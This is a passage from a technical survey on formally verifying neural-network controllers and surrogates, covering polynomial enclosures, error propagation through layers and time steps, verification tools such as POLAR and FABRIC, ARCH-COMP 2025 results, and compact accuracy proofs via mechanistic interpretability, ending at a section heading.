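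On the second system, Huang and colleagues also sampled the actual errors over the initial box. These were around 10^−12 for the ReLU network and 10^−4 for the sigmoid and tanh networks, while the bounds in the verification runs were between 0.009 and 0.02. Much of that difference comes from L·h, which could be as large as 0.01 under the settings used.

A large Lipschitz constant can make the method useless. For one controller of an inverted pendulum on a cart, the computed constant was 874.5, and the error bound became too large at the tenth of 25 steps. Huang and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the first, with a penalty on large constants. Its constant was 14.7, and the enclosures became much tighter. However, the new analysis applies only to the second network, so an engineer must either deploy that network or prove a bound on the difference between the two.

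### Why Taylor polynomials fail on wide sets

A Taylor polynomial of degree N matches a function's value and first N derivatives at one point, usually the centre of the region. It is extremely accurate close to that point. How far this accuracy extends depends on the function's *singularities*, the points where it blows up, including those at complex inputs.

The standard example is the Runge function 1/(1 + 25x²). It is smooth on the whole real line, but the denominator is zero at x = ±0.2i, a distance of 0.2 from the centre. Beyond that distance, adding terms makes the Taylor polynomial worse. At x = 1 the polynomial of degree 10 is

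1 − 25 + 625 − 15,625 + 390,625 − 9,765,625 = −9,390,024

whereas the function is 1/26. An enclosure over [−1, 1] has to cover the polynomial's range of about 9.4 million and add a remainder of the same size on each side. The function's own range has a width below 1. Xie and Alanwar report an enclosure 3 × 10^7 times too wide for this case, and one only 1.3 times the true width for a Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree.

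A Chebyshev polynomial of this kind agrees with the function at N + 1 points spread over the whole interval and crowded towards its ends. Its error obeys

|g(x) − q_N(x)| ≤ 4M/((ρ − 1)·ρ^N)

Here ρ > 1 sets the size of an ellipse in the complex plane whose foci are the ends of the interval. The ellipse must contain no singularity of g, and M bounds |g| on it. A small enough ellipse avoids any singularity that lies off the interval. A singularity near the interval forces a smaller ρ, so reaching a given error takes a higher degree, but the error still shrinks as the degree grows.

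This formula gives a proved remainder for the sigmoid on [−4, 4]. The sigmoid's nearest singularities are at ±πi. With ρ = 1.9, the ellipse extends 2.75 above the real axis, which is less than π, so it excludes them. One of Xie and Alanwar's lemmas then gives M ≈ 3.0, so the error at degree 10 is at most 4 × 3.0/(0.9 × 1.9^10) ≈ 0.022. A second formula, based on the eleventh derivative, gives a bound of about 0.009. Both bounds are sound, so their method can use the smaller one. The measured error is 0.00044, compared with 3.46 for the Taylor polynomial of degree 10.

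| Degree | Taylor | Bernstein | Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.092 | 0.031 |
| 8 | 2.1 | 0.059 | 0.0018 |
| 32 | 700 | 0.019 | 5.8 × 10^−11 |
| 64 | 1.6 million | 0.010 | 5.2 × 10^−14 |

These are Xie and Alanwar's measured errors for the sigmoid on the same interval. The Bernstein error is of order 1/N only for smooth functions like the sigmoid, though Xie and Alanwar state that rate for every function with a Lipschitz constant. The error shrinks more slowly when the function has kinks. For our braking controller, the Bernstein error at 15 metres is 0.098 at degree 16 and 0.050 at degree 64, so quadrupling the degree roughly halves the error, as the 1/√n in the ReachNN bound suggests.

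Xie and Alanwar prove a general limit for functions whose nearest singularities are a pair of simple poles, as in the sigmoid. Let d be the distance from the centre to these poles and tol the largest remainder we accept. At high degrees, a Taylor polynomial can certify a half-width of at most about

d · tol^{1/N}

For the sigmoid with tol = 10^−6, the calculated limit on d is 2.04 at degree 32, and the measured limit was within 2% of that. As the degree rises, the limit approaches π but does not pass it. Chebyshev polynomials have no such cap, and they passed π at about degree 20 and reached 1.81π at degree 48. For wide sets, the degree they need grows roughly in proportion to the width.

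The cap on width applies only to tight tolerances and high degrees. The sigmoid's degree-0 Taylor polynomial at 0 is the constant 1/2, which is within 0.5 of the sigmoid everywhere, so it meets a tolerance of 0.5 on an interval of any width.

Controllers that blend two modes often use a steep sigmoid σ(x/τ), whose nearest poles lie at ±πτi. A Taylor series converges only out to the nearest pole, which caps the radius of the set it can cover. The cap is smallest, at πτ, for sets centred on the switching point x = 0. Halving τ makes the switch twice as steep and halves this cap.

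### From UNKNOWN to PROVEN

To test the effect on complete proofs, Xie and Alanwar ran the same verifier with Taylor and Chebyshev polynomials of degree 4. One test system was an oscillator with the damping term x_2/(1 + x_1²), and another used a steep sigmoid to adjust its damping. The specification required both state variables to stay within ±3.2 for 100 steps and to end within ±0.5. For small initial sets, the verifier returned PROVEN with either polynomial. For larger ones, the Taylor enclosures blew up at steps 17 and 21 and the verifier returned UNKNOWN, while the Chebyshev version still returned PROVEN for both systems.

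The practical gain is much smaller than one would expect from the factor of 3 × 10^7. In three families of test systems, the verifier certified initial sets 1.07 to 1.22 times as wide with Chebyshev polynomials as with Taylor polynomials. The ratio reached 1.67 with neural controllers for TORA, a standard benchmark. The main limit on both versions was how the verifier re-encloses sets at each step. The two versions gave identical results for polynomial dynamics, which need no approximation, and their enclosures agreed to eight digits on the published benchmark instances.

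Part of Chebyshev's advantage over Taylor in early experiments came from loose Taylor remainders, which were 9 to 30 times the true error on the sigmoids. After Xie and Alanwar tightened them, ratios of 1.33 to 1.38 fell to between 1.09 and 1.22. An engineer with a loose Taylor enclosure should therefore check the remainder formula before changing the polynomial. Splitting the initial set also helps, though in one test Taylor needed two pieces and three runs to cover what Chebyshev certified in one.

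All these verdicts concern the discretised map. Extending them to continuous time requires the two additions described in the previous section, one for the integration formula's error and one for the motion between steps. Existing validated integrators can compute both. Xie and Alanwar omit them because they would be the same for both kinds of polynomial, and they expect the formula's error to be far smaller than their approximation errors. The comparison is justified without them, but certifying the physical oscillator requires a proved bound on the formula's error.

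For a pendulum, Xie and Alanwar's Taylor version certified initial sets 1.4 to 2.2 times as large as those from TMJets, a tool that certifies continuous motion. However, the Taylor version proved a weaker claim because of the missing link.

### Replacing known equations with a network

Sometimes a plant's equations are harder to analyse than a network that approximates them. A ReLU network divides its input space into polyhedra and is linear on each of them, so tools for piecewise linear systems can analyse the network even if the original equations contain exponentials or roots.

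Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2022), in *Neural Abstractions*, developed this idea for plants described by a differential equation dx/dt = f(x). They train a network N on sampled values of f and then ask a solver to find a point in the domain X where |f(x) − N(x)| exceeds a chosen ε. If the solver finds one, they add it and some nearby points to the training data and repeat. If the solver proves that no such point exists, they replace the plant with

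dx/dt = N(x) + e, with |e| ≤ ε

where e may vary freely over time. Every trajectory of the plant that stays in X is also a trajectory of this model, because we can choose e at each moment to be f(x) − N(x). So if the model avoids the unsafe states, these trajectories do too.

The solver dReal checked the error bounds, and SpaceEx, a tool for piecewise linear systems, computed the reachable sets. One network had 26 neurons, each either on or off. That allows about 67 million combinations, but only 8 occurred in the domain.

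The neural abstraction method was slower than Flow*, an established tool based on Taylor models, on the simpler plants. On a jet engine model, it took 215 seconds and Flow* took 1.3. On a model that nests an exponential inside a sine, Flow*'s enclosures became too large for a proof, while the neural abstraction gave one in 308 seconds. Flow* produced no result on three models with square or cube roots, whose slope becomes infinite at zero. A grid proof that uses a Lipschitz constant would also fail at such a point, because no finite constant exists there.

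The slowest step was proving the error bound. *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) made it much faster by dividing the domain into boxes and replacing f in each box with its tangent plus a proved bound on the remainder. A network verifier can then compare the network with a linear function, which is far easier than comparing it with f.

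Their water tank model shows the calculation. The water level x changes at the rate f(x) = 1.5 − √x, the domain runs from 0.1 to 10, and the network may be wrong by at most ε = 0.007. On the box from 3.5 to 4.5, the tangent at 4 is −0.5 − (x − 4)/4. The graph of f curves upwards, so it lies above the tangent, and the gap is largest at one end of the box. At 3.5 it is 0.0042 and at 4.5 it is 0.0037. Hence

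tangent ≤ f(x) ≤ tangent + 0.0042

The verifier must show that the network is never more than 0.007 above the tangent or more than 0.007 − 0.0042 = 0.0028 below it. These bounds prove the error bound on the box. Near x = 0.1 the graph bends more sharply, so a box with the same remainder can be only about a thirteenth as wide.

If the verifier reports a violation at some point, the program evaluates f there. A real violation disproves the bound. Otherwise the tangent was too crude, and the program splits the box and tries again. It splits only along the variables that contribute to the error, so a plant that is linear in most variables needs few boxes.

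Mathiesen and colleagues certified networks with three layers of 64 neurons for all ten of their benchmark systems, in 0.35 to 95 seconds each. dReal reached the one-hour limit on eight of the ten. The water tank took 0.56 seconds, compared with 459 for dReal. The largest system, a spacecraft model with seven variables, is the only one whose benchmark description gives neither an error bound nor a domain. Without them, a reader cannot use its "100% certified" result in a chain of surrogates. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the same tangent-plus-remainder construction to check barrier functions, which prove safety by separating the states a system can reach from the unsafe ones.

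Two further experiments show why an engineer should check what a small error measures. In the first, a network predicted the next 50 states of a system from its initial state. Its mean squared error on held-out data was 0.002, a typical error of about 0.045, which was within the tolerance of 0.1. The verifier certified 99.03% of the domain but found two initial states from which the network's error exceeded the tolerance at several points along the path.

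In the second, a network with 67,000 parameters replaced one with 4.2 million that had learned the Lorenz system, a chaotic model. Proving ε = 0.6 took 89 hours and covered 3.5 million boxes. The proof bounds the difference between the two networks, but no proved bound relates the large network, which learned from simulated trajectories, to the Lorenz equations. An error of 0.6 per step is also substantial. By the recursion in the previous section, it could reach 6 after ten steps even with L = 1, and errors grow faster in a chaotic system.

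### Choosing the degree and the pieces

If a remainder is too large for the proof to succeed, an engineer can raise the polynomial's degree, or divide the region and fit a separate polynomial to each piece. Wang, Huang and Zhu (2020) compared these two methods in *Energy-Efficient Control Adaptation with Safety Guarantees for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, using a neural controller with outputs between −1 and 1.

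| Approximation | Error bound |
|---|---|
| One polynomial of degree 3 | 0.27 |
| One polynomial of degree 5 | 0.169 |
| One polynomial of degree 7 | 0.163 |
| Three polynomials of degree 3 | 0.102 |

The polynomials were needed to compute an *invariant set*, a set of states that the system never leaves once inside. With the error of 0.27, the solver returned an empty set, so the proof established nothing. The degree-7 polynomial gave a small invariant set after 41 hours. Three degree-3 polynomials gave a larger one in about 2 hours. A high degree slows every later calculation with the polynomial, and here it improved accuracy only a little.

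*Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) replaces each activation function with straight segments and a bound on their error. An optimisation algorithm divides a fixed total number of segments among the neurons, not necessarily equally, to make the network's worst-case error bound as small as possible.

Splitting takes especially little computation for functions that are already Bernstein polynomials, such as the activation functions of the networks in *BernBRS* (2026). On its interval, a polynomial in Bernstein form stays between its smallest and largest coefficients. When the interval is split, each new coefficient is a weighted average of the old ones, so the bounds never widen. Computing the new bounds for a polynomial of degree n takes about n² arithmetic operations and no sampling or refitting.

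Either choice requires much more computation as the number of inputs grows. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 in each variable has 16 coefficients for two inputs and about a million for ten. Halving a region along every input produces 4 boxes for two inputs and 1,024 for ten. Huang et al. and Wang et al. both name high-dimensional inputs as a limit of their methods.

### When the state leaves the domain

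A smaller domain usually gives a smaller remainder, but the polynomial can be badly wrong just outside that domain. Our braking polynomial (1 − t)² has an error of at most 0.25 between 10 and 20 metres. At 30 metres, where t = 2, it gives full braking, while the controller does not brake at all.

The definition of safety in Abate and colleagues' *Neural Abstractions* covers a trajectory only while it stays in the domain X. The theorem therefore does not rule out a plant leaving X and later reaching an unsafe state, and the guarantee needs a separate proof that the plant stays in X for the whole period of interest. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) certifies error bounds for networks that estimate a system's hidden state, but only on a region chosen in advance. It leaves better ways of choosing that region to future work.

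If a surrogate replaces a digital controller, the state has to be inside the surrogate's valid domain only at the start of each control step, when the controller reads it. The plant's equations apply all the time, so a surrogate for the plant also requires the state to stay in the domain between steps, and checking the enclosures only at the sampling instants is not enough.

At every control step, Huang and colleagues fit a new polynomial on a box that contains the current enclosure, rather than using one large domain, so the controller's inputs are inside that polynomial's domain by construction. This works for a finite number of steps. To cover an unlimited period, Wang and colleagues fit their polynomials over the entire safe region and then compute an invariant set inside it. A system that starts in the invariant set never leaves the region where the error bounds hold, as long as outside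 disturbances stay within the assumed limits.

The certified domain can also have holes. When a proof succeeds on only 99% of the boxes, Mathiesen and colleagues suggest restricting the system to those boxes. The later proof must then treat every uncertified box as forbidden, even if it is far from any unsafe state.

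## Carrying the error through layers and time steps

A remainder bounds the error of one replacement over one region. To prove a property of a closed loop, a verifier must carry that error through every layer of the network and then through dozens of time steps. Bounds that are tight for one layer or one step often become useless after many of them. An enclosure can grow even while the true states move closer together, because the verifier loses information each time it stores a set in a simpler form.

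### Why enclosures grow when the true set does not

The earlier result of [−1, 1] for x − x is an example of the *dependency problem*, which arises in every feedback loop because the controller's command depends on the state that it corrects. Suppose a vehicle is x metres from the centre of its lane and the controller moves it back by u = 0.5x at each step:

x_next = x − u = 0.5x

The vehicle's true distance from the centre halves at each step. But if x starts in [−1, 1] and the verifier keeps only the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], it computes [−1.5, 1.5] for x_next. It has to allow for a vehicle that is 1 metre left of centre and steers further left, although the controller never does that. After ten steps the computed interval extends about 58 metres to each side, while every real vehicle is within 1 millimetre of the centre.

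The *wrapping effect* comes from the shape of the enclosure. For example, a system might rotate a square with sides of length 1, centred at the origin and parallel to the axes, by 45 degrees at each step. After one step the square stands on a corner, so the smallest box around it with sides parallel to the axes is as wide as its diagonal, √2. The next step rotates this whole box, including corners that no real state occupies, and the width grows by a factor of √2 again. After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the original square, although the true set has not grown. In the earlier error recursion, this rotation has L = √2 when the error is measured by its largest component, but L = 1 when it is measured by Euclidean length.

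Shorter time steps make the wrapping worse. A full turn widens the box 16-fold when made in eight rotations of 45 degrees, but about 480-fold when made in 360 rotations of 1 degree. Combining the rotations before drawing a box helps. For example, ten rotations of 45 degrees add up to 450 degrees, which maps the square onto itself, so a single box drawn at the end is exact.

In nonlinear systems the growth can also accelerate, because a wider set makes each new approximation less accurate. Suppose, for example, that one step turns an enclosure of radius r into one of radius 0.5r + r², where r² is the approximation error. Starting from r = 0.4, the radius shrinks to 0.026 in eight steps. Starting from r = 0.6, it grows to about 6,900 over the same eight steps. A verifier can therefore work well for initial sets up to a certain size and fail completely for slightly larger ones.

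### Bounds through the layers of a network

A layer multiplies its inputs by a weight matrix W, adds a bias vector b and applies an activation function to each result. The simplest way to bound its output is *interval bound propagation*. If the inputs lie within r of a centre c, component by component, then the weighted sums lie within |W|r of Wc + b, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. If the activation function is increasing, as ReLU and sigmoid are, applying it to both ends of each interval gives the range of the layer's output, which is then used as the input range for the next layer.

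This costs little more than running the network, but it ignores the fact that the neurons in a layer share their inputs. Consider a network with two hidden neurons that computes

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|

For x in [−1, 1], each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so interval propagation gives [0, 2] for y. The true range is [0, 1] because the two neurons are never active together.

*Linear bound propagation* keeps each neuron's dependence on the input. On [−1, 1], ReLU(x) lies between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2, and ReLU(−x) lies between −x/2 and −x/2 + 1/2. When we add these bounds, the terms in x cancel and we get [0, 1], which is exact. For a whole network f, the result is a pair of linear functions with

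W₁x + b₁ ≤ f(x) ≤ W₂x + b₂

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains that a forward method bounds each layer without considering the layers after it, and the losses in precision accumulate. CROWN, a widely used method, works backward from the output and takes the later layers into account, which often gives much tighter bounds with a moderate amount of extra computation.

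A verifier that passes only the command's range to the plant loses the link between state and action, however tight these bounds are. In the lane example, [−0.5, 0.5] was the exact range of u, and the enclosure still grew by half at every step.

### Taylor models in POLAR

POLAR, the tool by Huang and colleagues, keeps that link by writing every quantity as a polynomial in the initial state x₀ plus a remainder interval. Let (p, I) and (q, J) be two such Taylor models. The rules for adding and multiplying them are

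(p, I) + (q, J) = (p + q, I + J)

(p, I) × (q, J) = (pq − r, I·B(q) + B(p)·J + I·J + B(r))

Here B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p, and r collects the terms of pq whose degree exceeds a chosen limit. Repeated occurrences of a variable can cancel in the polynomials, which follow ordinary algebra, but not in the remainders, which follow interval arithmetic.

One control step works as follows:

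1. Begin with a Taylor model of the current state as a function of x₀.
2. Multiply it by the first layer's weights and add the biases.
3. Bound the range of each neuron's input, and compute a polynomial with a remainder for the activation function on that range.
4. Insert the Taylor model of the input into this polynomial, drop the terms above the degree limit and add their range to the remainder.
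5. Repeat for the other layers, which gives the command as a function of x₀.
6. Hold the command constant, and enclose the solution of the plant's differential equation over one control period.

Approximating the activation functions, dropping terms and solving the differential equation all add new error. The old remainder also passes through every multiplication. Since the state and command are both functions of x₀, they can partly cancel when the plant combines them. In the lane example, a state x₀ and a command 0.5x₀ ± 0.01 give a next state of 0.5x₀ ± 0.01, instead of the interval [−1.5, 1.5].

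The most accurate polynomial for an activation function is not always the best one to insert. Huang and colleagues compare two cubic approximations of the sigmoid. The more accurate one has larger coefficients, so it magnifies the incoming remainder more and produces a larger total remainder. POLAR therefore computes both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keeps the one that leaves the smaller remainder after insertion. In tests on a quadrotor, POLAR kept the Bernstein polynomial for fewer than 10% of the neurons, mostly when the sets were large.

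### Early comparisons between tools

The hardest system in Huang and colleagues' 2021 experiments was a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a sigmoid neural-network controller. POLAR enclosed the reachable states over 50 control steps in 1,271 seconds. Verisig 2.0, which also uses Taylor models, took more than five hours for three steps, and at the fourth step the remainders in its Taylor models of the controller's output reached 10^15. NNV, which encloses the network's output range, ran out of memory during the first step.

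*POLAR-Express* (2023) extended the comparison to six other tools and reached a verdict on all 29 combinations of plant and controller in its main results. The most informative competitor was a simple pairing of two strong programs, with the network verifier α,β-CROWN bounding the range of the command and Flow* enclosing the motion of the plant. It proved none of the 29 properties and disproved two. On adaptive cruise control it ran for 1,806 seconds without a verdict, while POLAR-Express finished in under 3 seconds. The developers of POLAR-Express ran these tests and tuned the settings of every tool, so the exact times deserve less weight than the failure of range-only analysis across so many systems.

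In the same tests, CORA, another reachability tool, computed sets for the quadrotor that did not contain the simulated trajectories, so the sets were unsound. Anyone can repeat this check by plotting simulated runs over a computed set. A run outside the set proves that something is wrong, but a set can be unsound even when every plotted run stays inside it.

### Splitting the initial set

The simplest remedy for a growing enclosure is to cut the initial set into smaller pieces. In a system like 0.5r + r², a single cut can make the enclosure shrink instead of growing explosively. The pieces are independent, so computers can process them in parallel. But even a small system can need many pieces, and NNV needed 1,400 to verify a pendulum with only two state variables (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*).

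Shen and Chou reduce the cost per piece with a Taylor model of fixed size. They write the state as

c + Az + I

where z contains the initial variables and time, c is a vector, A is a matrix and I is the remainder. An optional extra term captures some curvature. Because every model has the same shape, a graphics processor can handle many of them at once. For neural networks, their tool DiffReach uses CROWN with equal slopes for the upper and lower bounds, which makes the result another model of this form. The command therefore keeps its linear dependence on the state.

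In one test, cutting the initial set into eight pieces reduced the enclosure's volume from 91.9 to 27.6 and raised the running time from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. Twenty steps of gradient-based refinement reduced the volume further, to 18.2, but took 108 milliseconds.

DiffReach enclosed 100 time steps of a swarm of six coupled quadrotors, with 72 state variables, in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. In the position variables, the enclosures were on average 1.37 times as wide as the region covered by 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs can miss extreme states, so the true excess is probably smaller.

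Splitting helped less on a robot arm with ten joints and 40 state variables. Using 512 pieces reduced the vertical width of the enclosure for the arm's tip from 1.23 to 0.90, while the simulated runs spanned 0.63. That many pieces are enough to halve the ranges of only nine of the 40 variables.

Long horizons remain difficult even at this speed. When Shen and Chou extended the analysis of a neural quadrotor controller to up to five times the original horizon, 42% of the runs ended with infinitely large enclosures. Splitting the three orientation angles reduced this to 24%.

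### Symbolic remainders

Taylor models delay the dependency problem but do not remove it, because the remainders still follow interval arithmetic. Suppose the state in the lane example already has a remainder of ±r, and the verifier's bound on the controller adds ±0.01 at each step. The command then has a remainder of ±(0.5r + 0.01). Interval arithmetic treats this as unrelated to the state's own remainder, so the next state gets

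r_next = r + 0.5r + 0.01 = 1.5r + 0.01

An error of 1 centimetre per step produces a remainder of 1.13 metres after ten steps and 66 metres after twenty. The true accumulated error never exceeds 2 centimetres, because the controller halves old errors at each step.

A *symbolic remainder* fixes this by giving each new error its own variable, e₁, e₂ and so on, each between −1 and 1. The states become

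x₁ = 0.5x₀ + 0.01e₁

x₂ = 0.25x₀ + 0.005e₁ + 0.01e₂

The coefficients of the old errors now shrink as they should, and their sum stays below 0.02. But each new error adds a variable, so a long analysis must eventually merge some of the variables.

POLAR uses this idea inside the network. It stores the original remainder box and the product of the matrices that have acted on it, as we did with the ten rotations, instead of enclosing the remainder in a new box after every layer. It computes an interval only at the network's output. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of layers, rather than linearly as in the plain method.

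Despite the extra work they require, symbolic remainders can shorten the whole calculation. Huang and colleagues measured the remainder in the quadrotor's altitude after 50 steps, with polynomials of degree 3 and an initial set of radius 0.05. Symbolic remainders reduced it from 0.00052 to 0.000065, and the total time fell from 273 to 251 seconds because the later calculations involved smaller sets. With radius 0.1 and degree 2, plain Taylor models failed to complete the 50 steps, but adding symbolic remainders alone was enough. With radius 0.4, only degree 4 together with symbolic remainders and Bernstein polynomials succeeded.

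### Shrink wrapping

*Shrink wrapping* replaces a Taylor model that has a large remainder with a slightly larger polynomial that has none. In the simplest version, the verifier computes an interval [a, b] for each state variable and rewrites the variable as

(a + b)/2 + s(b − a)/2, with s in [−1, 1]

In the lane example, 0.5x₀ ± 0.01 becomes 0.51s. The next step halves the whole expression, and the old error no longer grows. Rewriting adds no error when there is only one variable, because an interval describes the set exactly. With several variables, rewriting encloses the set in a box, and doing this at every step of the rotation example would bring back the 32-fold growth. Verifiers therefore shrink-wrap only when the remainder becomes large, and more refined versions of the method use shapes other than boxes.

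Le, McCandless and colleagues (2026) needed both remedies in *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* to verify controllers that compute each command by gradient descent. Such a controller predicts the next few states, calculates a cost and adjusts its planned commands several times before it acts. The verifier has to follow each adjustment. For a cart that balances a pole, the controller makes eight adjustments per command and issues ten commands per second, or 400 adjustments in five seconds. The formula for one component of the gradient has 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

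Le and colleagues shrink-wrap the planned commands separately, by turning their remainders into temporary variables, because boxing the commands together with the physical state would lose too much information. Before the verifier applies the command to the plant, it bounds every term that contains a temporary variable and moves the result back into the remainder. The predicted states also get symbolic remainders. Without these measures, the enclosures for the cart diverged partway through the run.

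Even with them, the proofs cover very small ranges of starting positions. For a two-dimensional quadcopter, the starting positions formed a square with sides of 0.02 millimetres, all other variables had exact starting values, and the analysis took 4,237 seconds. Covering a square with sides of 10 centimetres this way would take 25 million runs, or more than 3,000 years on one processor core. The analysis of the cart took 19,570 seconds for starting positions within a range of 0.1 millimetres.

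Shrink wrapping is more practical for plants with simple equations and no neural controller. *TERA* (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026) presents a Python tool that supports shrink wrapping and rounds every remainder correctly. The tool enclosed a seven-variable biochemical reaction network over 20 time units in 13 seconds. It also handles some random systems, with enclosures that hold with a chosen probability. It does not yet support neural controllers, but this is planned.

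### Analysing several steps at once

The methods so far carry a set from each step to the next. Another approach puts several steps into one optimisation problem. *Concrete* reachability computes a box for x₁ from the box for x₀, then a box for x₂ from that box. *Symbolic* reachability keeps x₁ as a variable, minimises and maximises each component of x₂ subject to the equations for both steps, and computes a box only for x₂. When a square of width 1 is rotated twice by 45 degrees, the concrete method gives a box of width 2 and the symbolic method the exact width of 1.

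The optimisation problem grows with every step. A common formulation is a mixed-integer linear program, which has linear constraints but requires some variables to be whole numbers. Each ReLU that could be on or off needs such a variable at every time step, and in the worst case the solution time grows exponentially with the number of these variables. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) therefore run the concrete method first, use its boxes to limit the intermediate states, and then solve blocks of up to ten steps symbolically.

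FABRIC also reduces the number of steps over which forward error accumulates, by computing backward from the obstacle as well as forward from the initial states. For a unicycle model with 50 steps, it computes 47 forward and 3 backward. The backward sets enclose every state that *may* reach the obstacle in those 3 steps. If the forward sets avoid the obstacle and the last one also avoids the backward sets, the system is safe.

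For a proof that the system reaches a goal, the last forward set must lie inside a set of states that are all certain to reach it, so the backward calculation must instead err on the side of making this set too small. FABRIC can find candidates for the smaller set by sampling, but sampling doesn't prove that every state in a candidate reaches the target. FABRIC therefore encloses the forward motion of the whole candidate and accepts the candidate only if that enclosure lies inside the target.

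A backward enclosure starts out very loose because the earlier state is initially constrained only to the operating domain. FABRIC tightens the enclosure by repeating the calculation with each result as the new domain. On a model of a rotating rigid body, this reduced the enclosure's volume from 25,700 to 125.

The table gives the times in seconds for the largest controllers. A single forward run checks both the goal and the obstacle, while FABRIC needs a separate run for each.

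| System | Forward only | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Rotating rigid body | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

The combination saves time on the unicycle but wastes it on the other two systems, except when an engineer only needs to show that the rigid body avoids its unsafe states. Akinwande and colleagues chose the number of backward steps by hand and left automating that choice to future work.

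### What tools could verify in 2025

ARCH-COMP is a friendly yearly competition for tools that verify dynamical systems. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues describe the 2025 round for neural network controllers, in which five tools attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table shows a selection.

| Benchmark | State variables | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | All five tools verified it |
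| Unicycle | 4 | CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach verified it |
| Double pendulum, first controller | 4 | CROWN-Reach verified it in 67 seconds and JuliaReach in 40 minutes; CORA could not decide |
| Quadrotor | 12 | CORA verified it in 30 seconds and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes; JuliaReach could not decide |
| Airplane | 12 | Four tools found a violation |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | No tool verified it |
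| Cart and pole | 4 | CORA verified it for a smaller initial set |

The number of state variables is a poor predictor of how hard a system is to verify. Two tools verified the quadrotor, which has 12 variables, but no tool that reported a result verified the full spacecraft docking problem, which has four variables and nearly linear behaviour. The docking problem's initial set is wide, with positions from 70 to 106 in each direction, and the analysis covers 40 control steps. CORA's simulations of the docking looked stable, but its enclosures became extremely large. JuliaReach completed a proof only after halving the range of initial velocities in both directions.

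CROWN-Reach combines bounds from the CROWN family with Taylor models from Flow*, as did the combination that proved nothing in the 2023 comparison. But CROWN-Reach joins them symbolically instead of passing on only the command's range. It reached verdicts on ten of the 12 benchmarks. It also splits the initial sets, into 1,024 pieces for the quadrotor, so joining the methods symbolically doesn't account for the whole improvement.

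Training a controller on sets of states, instead of on single points as is usual, can make it easier to verify. In one benchmark, a robot must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. The verification tool CORA took 423 seconds to verify a controller trained on single points, and 2 seconds to verify one of the same size trained on sets.

A result marked as verified may cover less than the benchmark requires. CORA's summary marks the cart and pole as verified, with an asterisk, but the proof applies to an initial set with every side reduced to 40% of its length, which in four dimensions is 2.6% of the original volume.

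The tools may also have analysed different systems. Four verified a pendulum whose controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, but the fifth, immrax, found a violation. Because immrax supports only controllers that react continuously, it had replaced the sampled controller with a continuous one, and a simulation confirmed that the continuous version misses the safe range. Both verdicts can be correct, but immrax's applies to the benchmark only if someone bounds the difference between the two controllers. The same condition applies to the benchmarks immrax verified, including adaptive cruise control.

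## Replacing a network's weights with a human-readable explanation

The methods in the last two sections bound a network's output without explaining what the network has learned to do. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* study a network's trained weights to work out what algorithm the network implements, and their explanation can also serve as a surrogate. The explanation is much simpler than the network, so a proof based on it can be much shorter. But no explanation fits a trained network exactly, so the proof has to bound whatever the explanation leaves out.

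### How an explanation becomes a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use explanations to prove lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a network answers correctly. A *compact proof* consists of a program C, which computes a number from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument that for every network M of the given architecture

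C(M) ≤ accuracy(M)

Running C on a particular network then gives a proved bound on that network's accuracy. Gross and colleagues judge the underlying explanation by how close the bound comes to the true accuracy and by how little computation C needs. C could always return 0, which is valid and takes almost no computation but is useless. It could also run the network on every input to get the exact accuracy, but for realistic networks this would never finish. A good explanation should allow a bound almost as tight with a small fraction of that computation.

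C computes some parts of the network exactly and only bounds the others, and the explanation determines which. The inequality must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation makes the link loose but never invalid. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) includes this requirement in its definition of a verifier.

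### Finding the largest of K numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in their random seed, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each network has one layer with a single *attention head*. The head gives every number in the sequence a score, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds up the numbers' contributions, each multiplied by its weight. A separate path carries the last number directly to the output.

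A number's score rises by about 1.24 for each unit of size. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so 40 gets about 3.4 times the weight of 39 and about 41 times that of 37. The head then copies the number with the most weight to the output. The direct path and the order of the numbers hardly matter.

From this explanation, Gross and colleagues developed 102 proof strategies. The table shows five of them, with average bounds over the 151 networks.

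| Strategy | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also assume the worst about all clearly smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Also split the attention matrix | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Split the attention and direct-path matrices, with cheaper bounds on the leftovers | 2 million | 28.3% |

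The second strategy works because the head computes a weighted average, so if the network is right on every simplified version of a sequence, it is also right on the sequence itself. In a simplified version, every number other than the largest and the last equals one of those two or a single third number.

The savings grow with the length of the sequence. For 20 numbers, running every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, far more than any computer could perform. Using the second strategy, Gross and colleagues proved an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes. They tested their strategies on another 604 networks with longer sequences or a larger range of numbers.

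### Splitting the attention matrix

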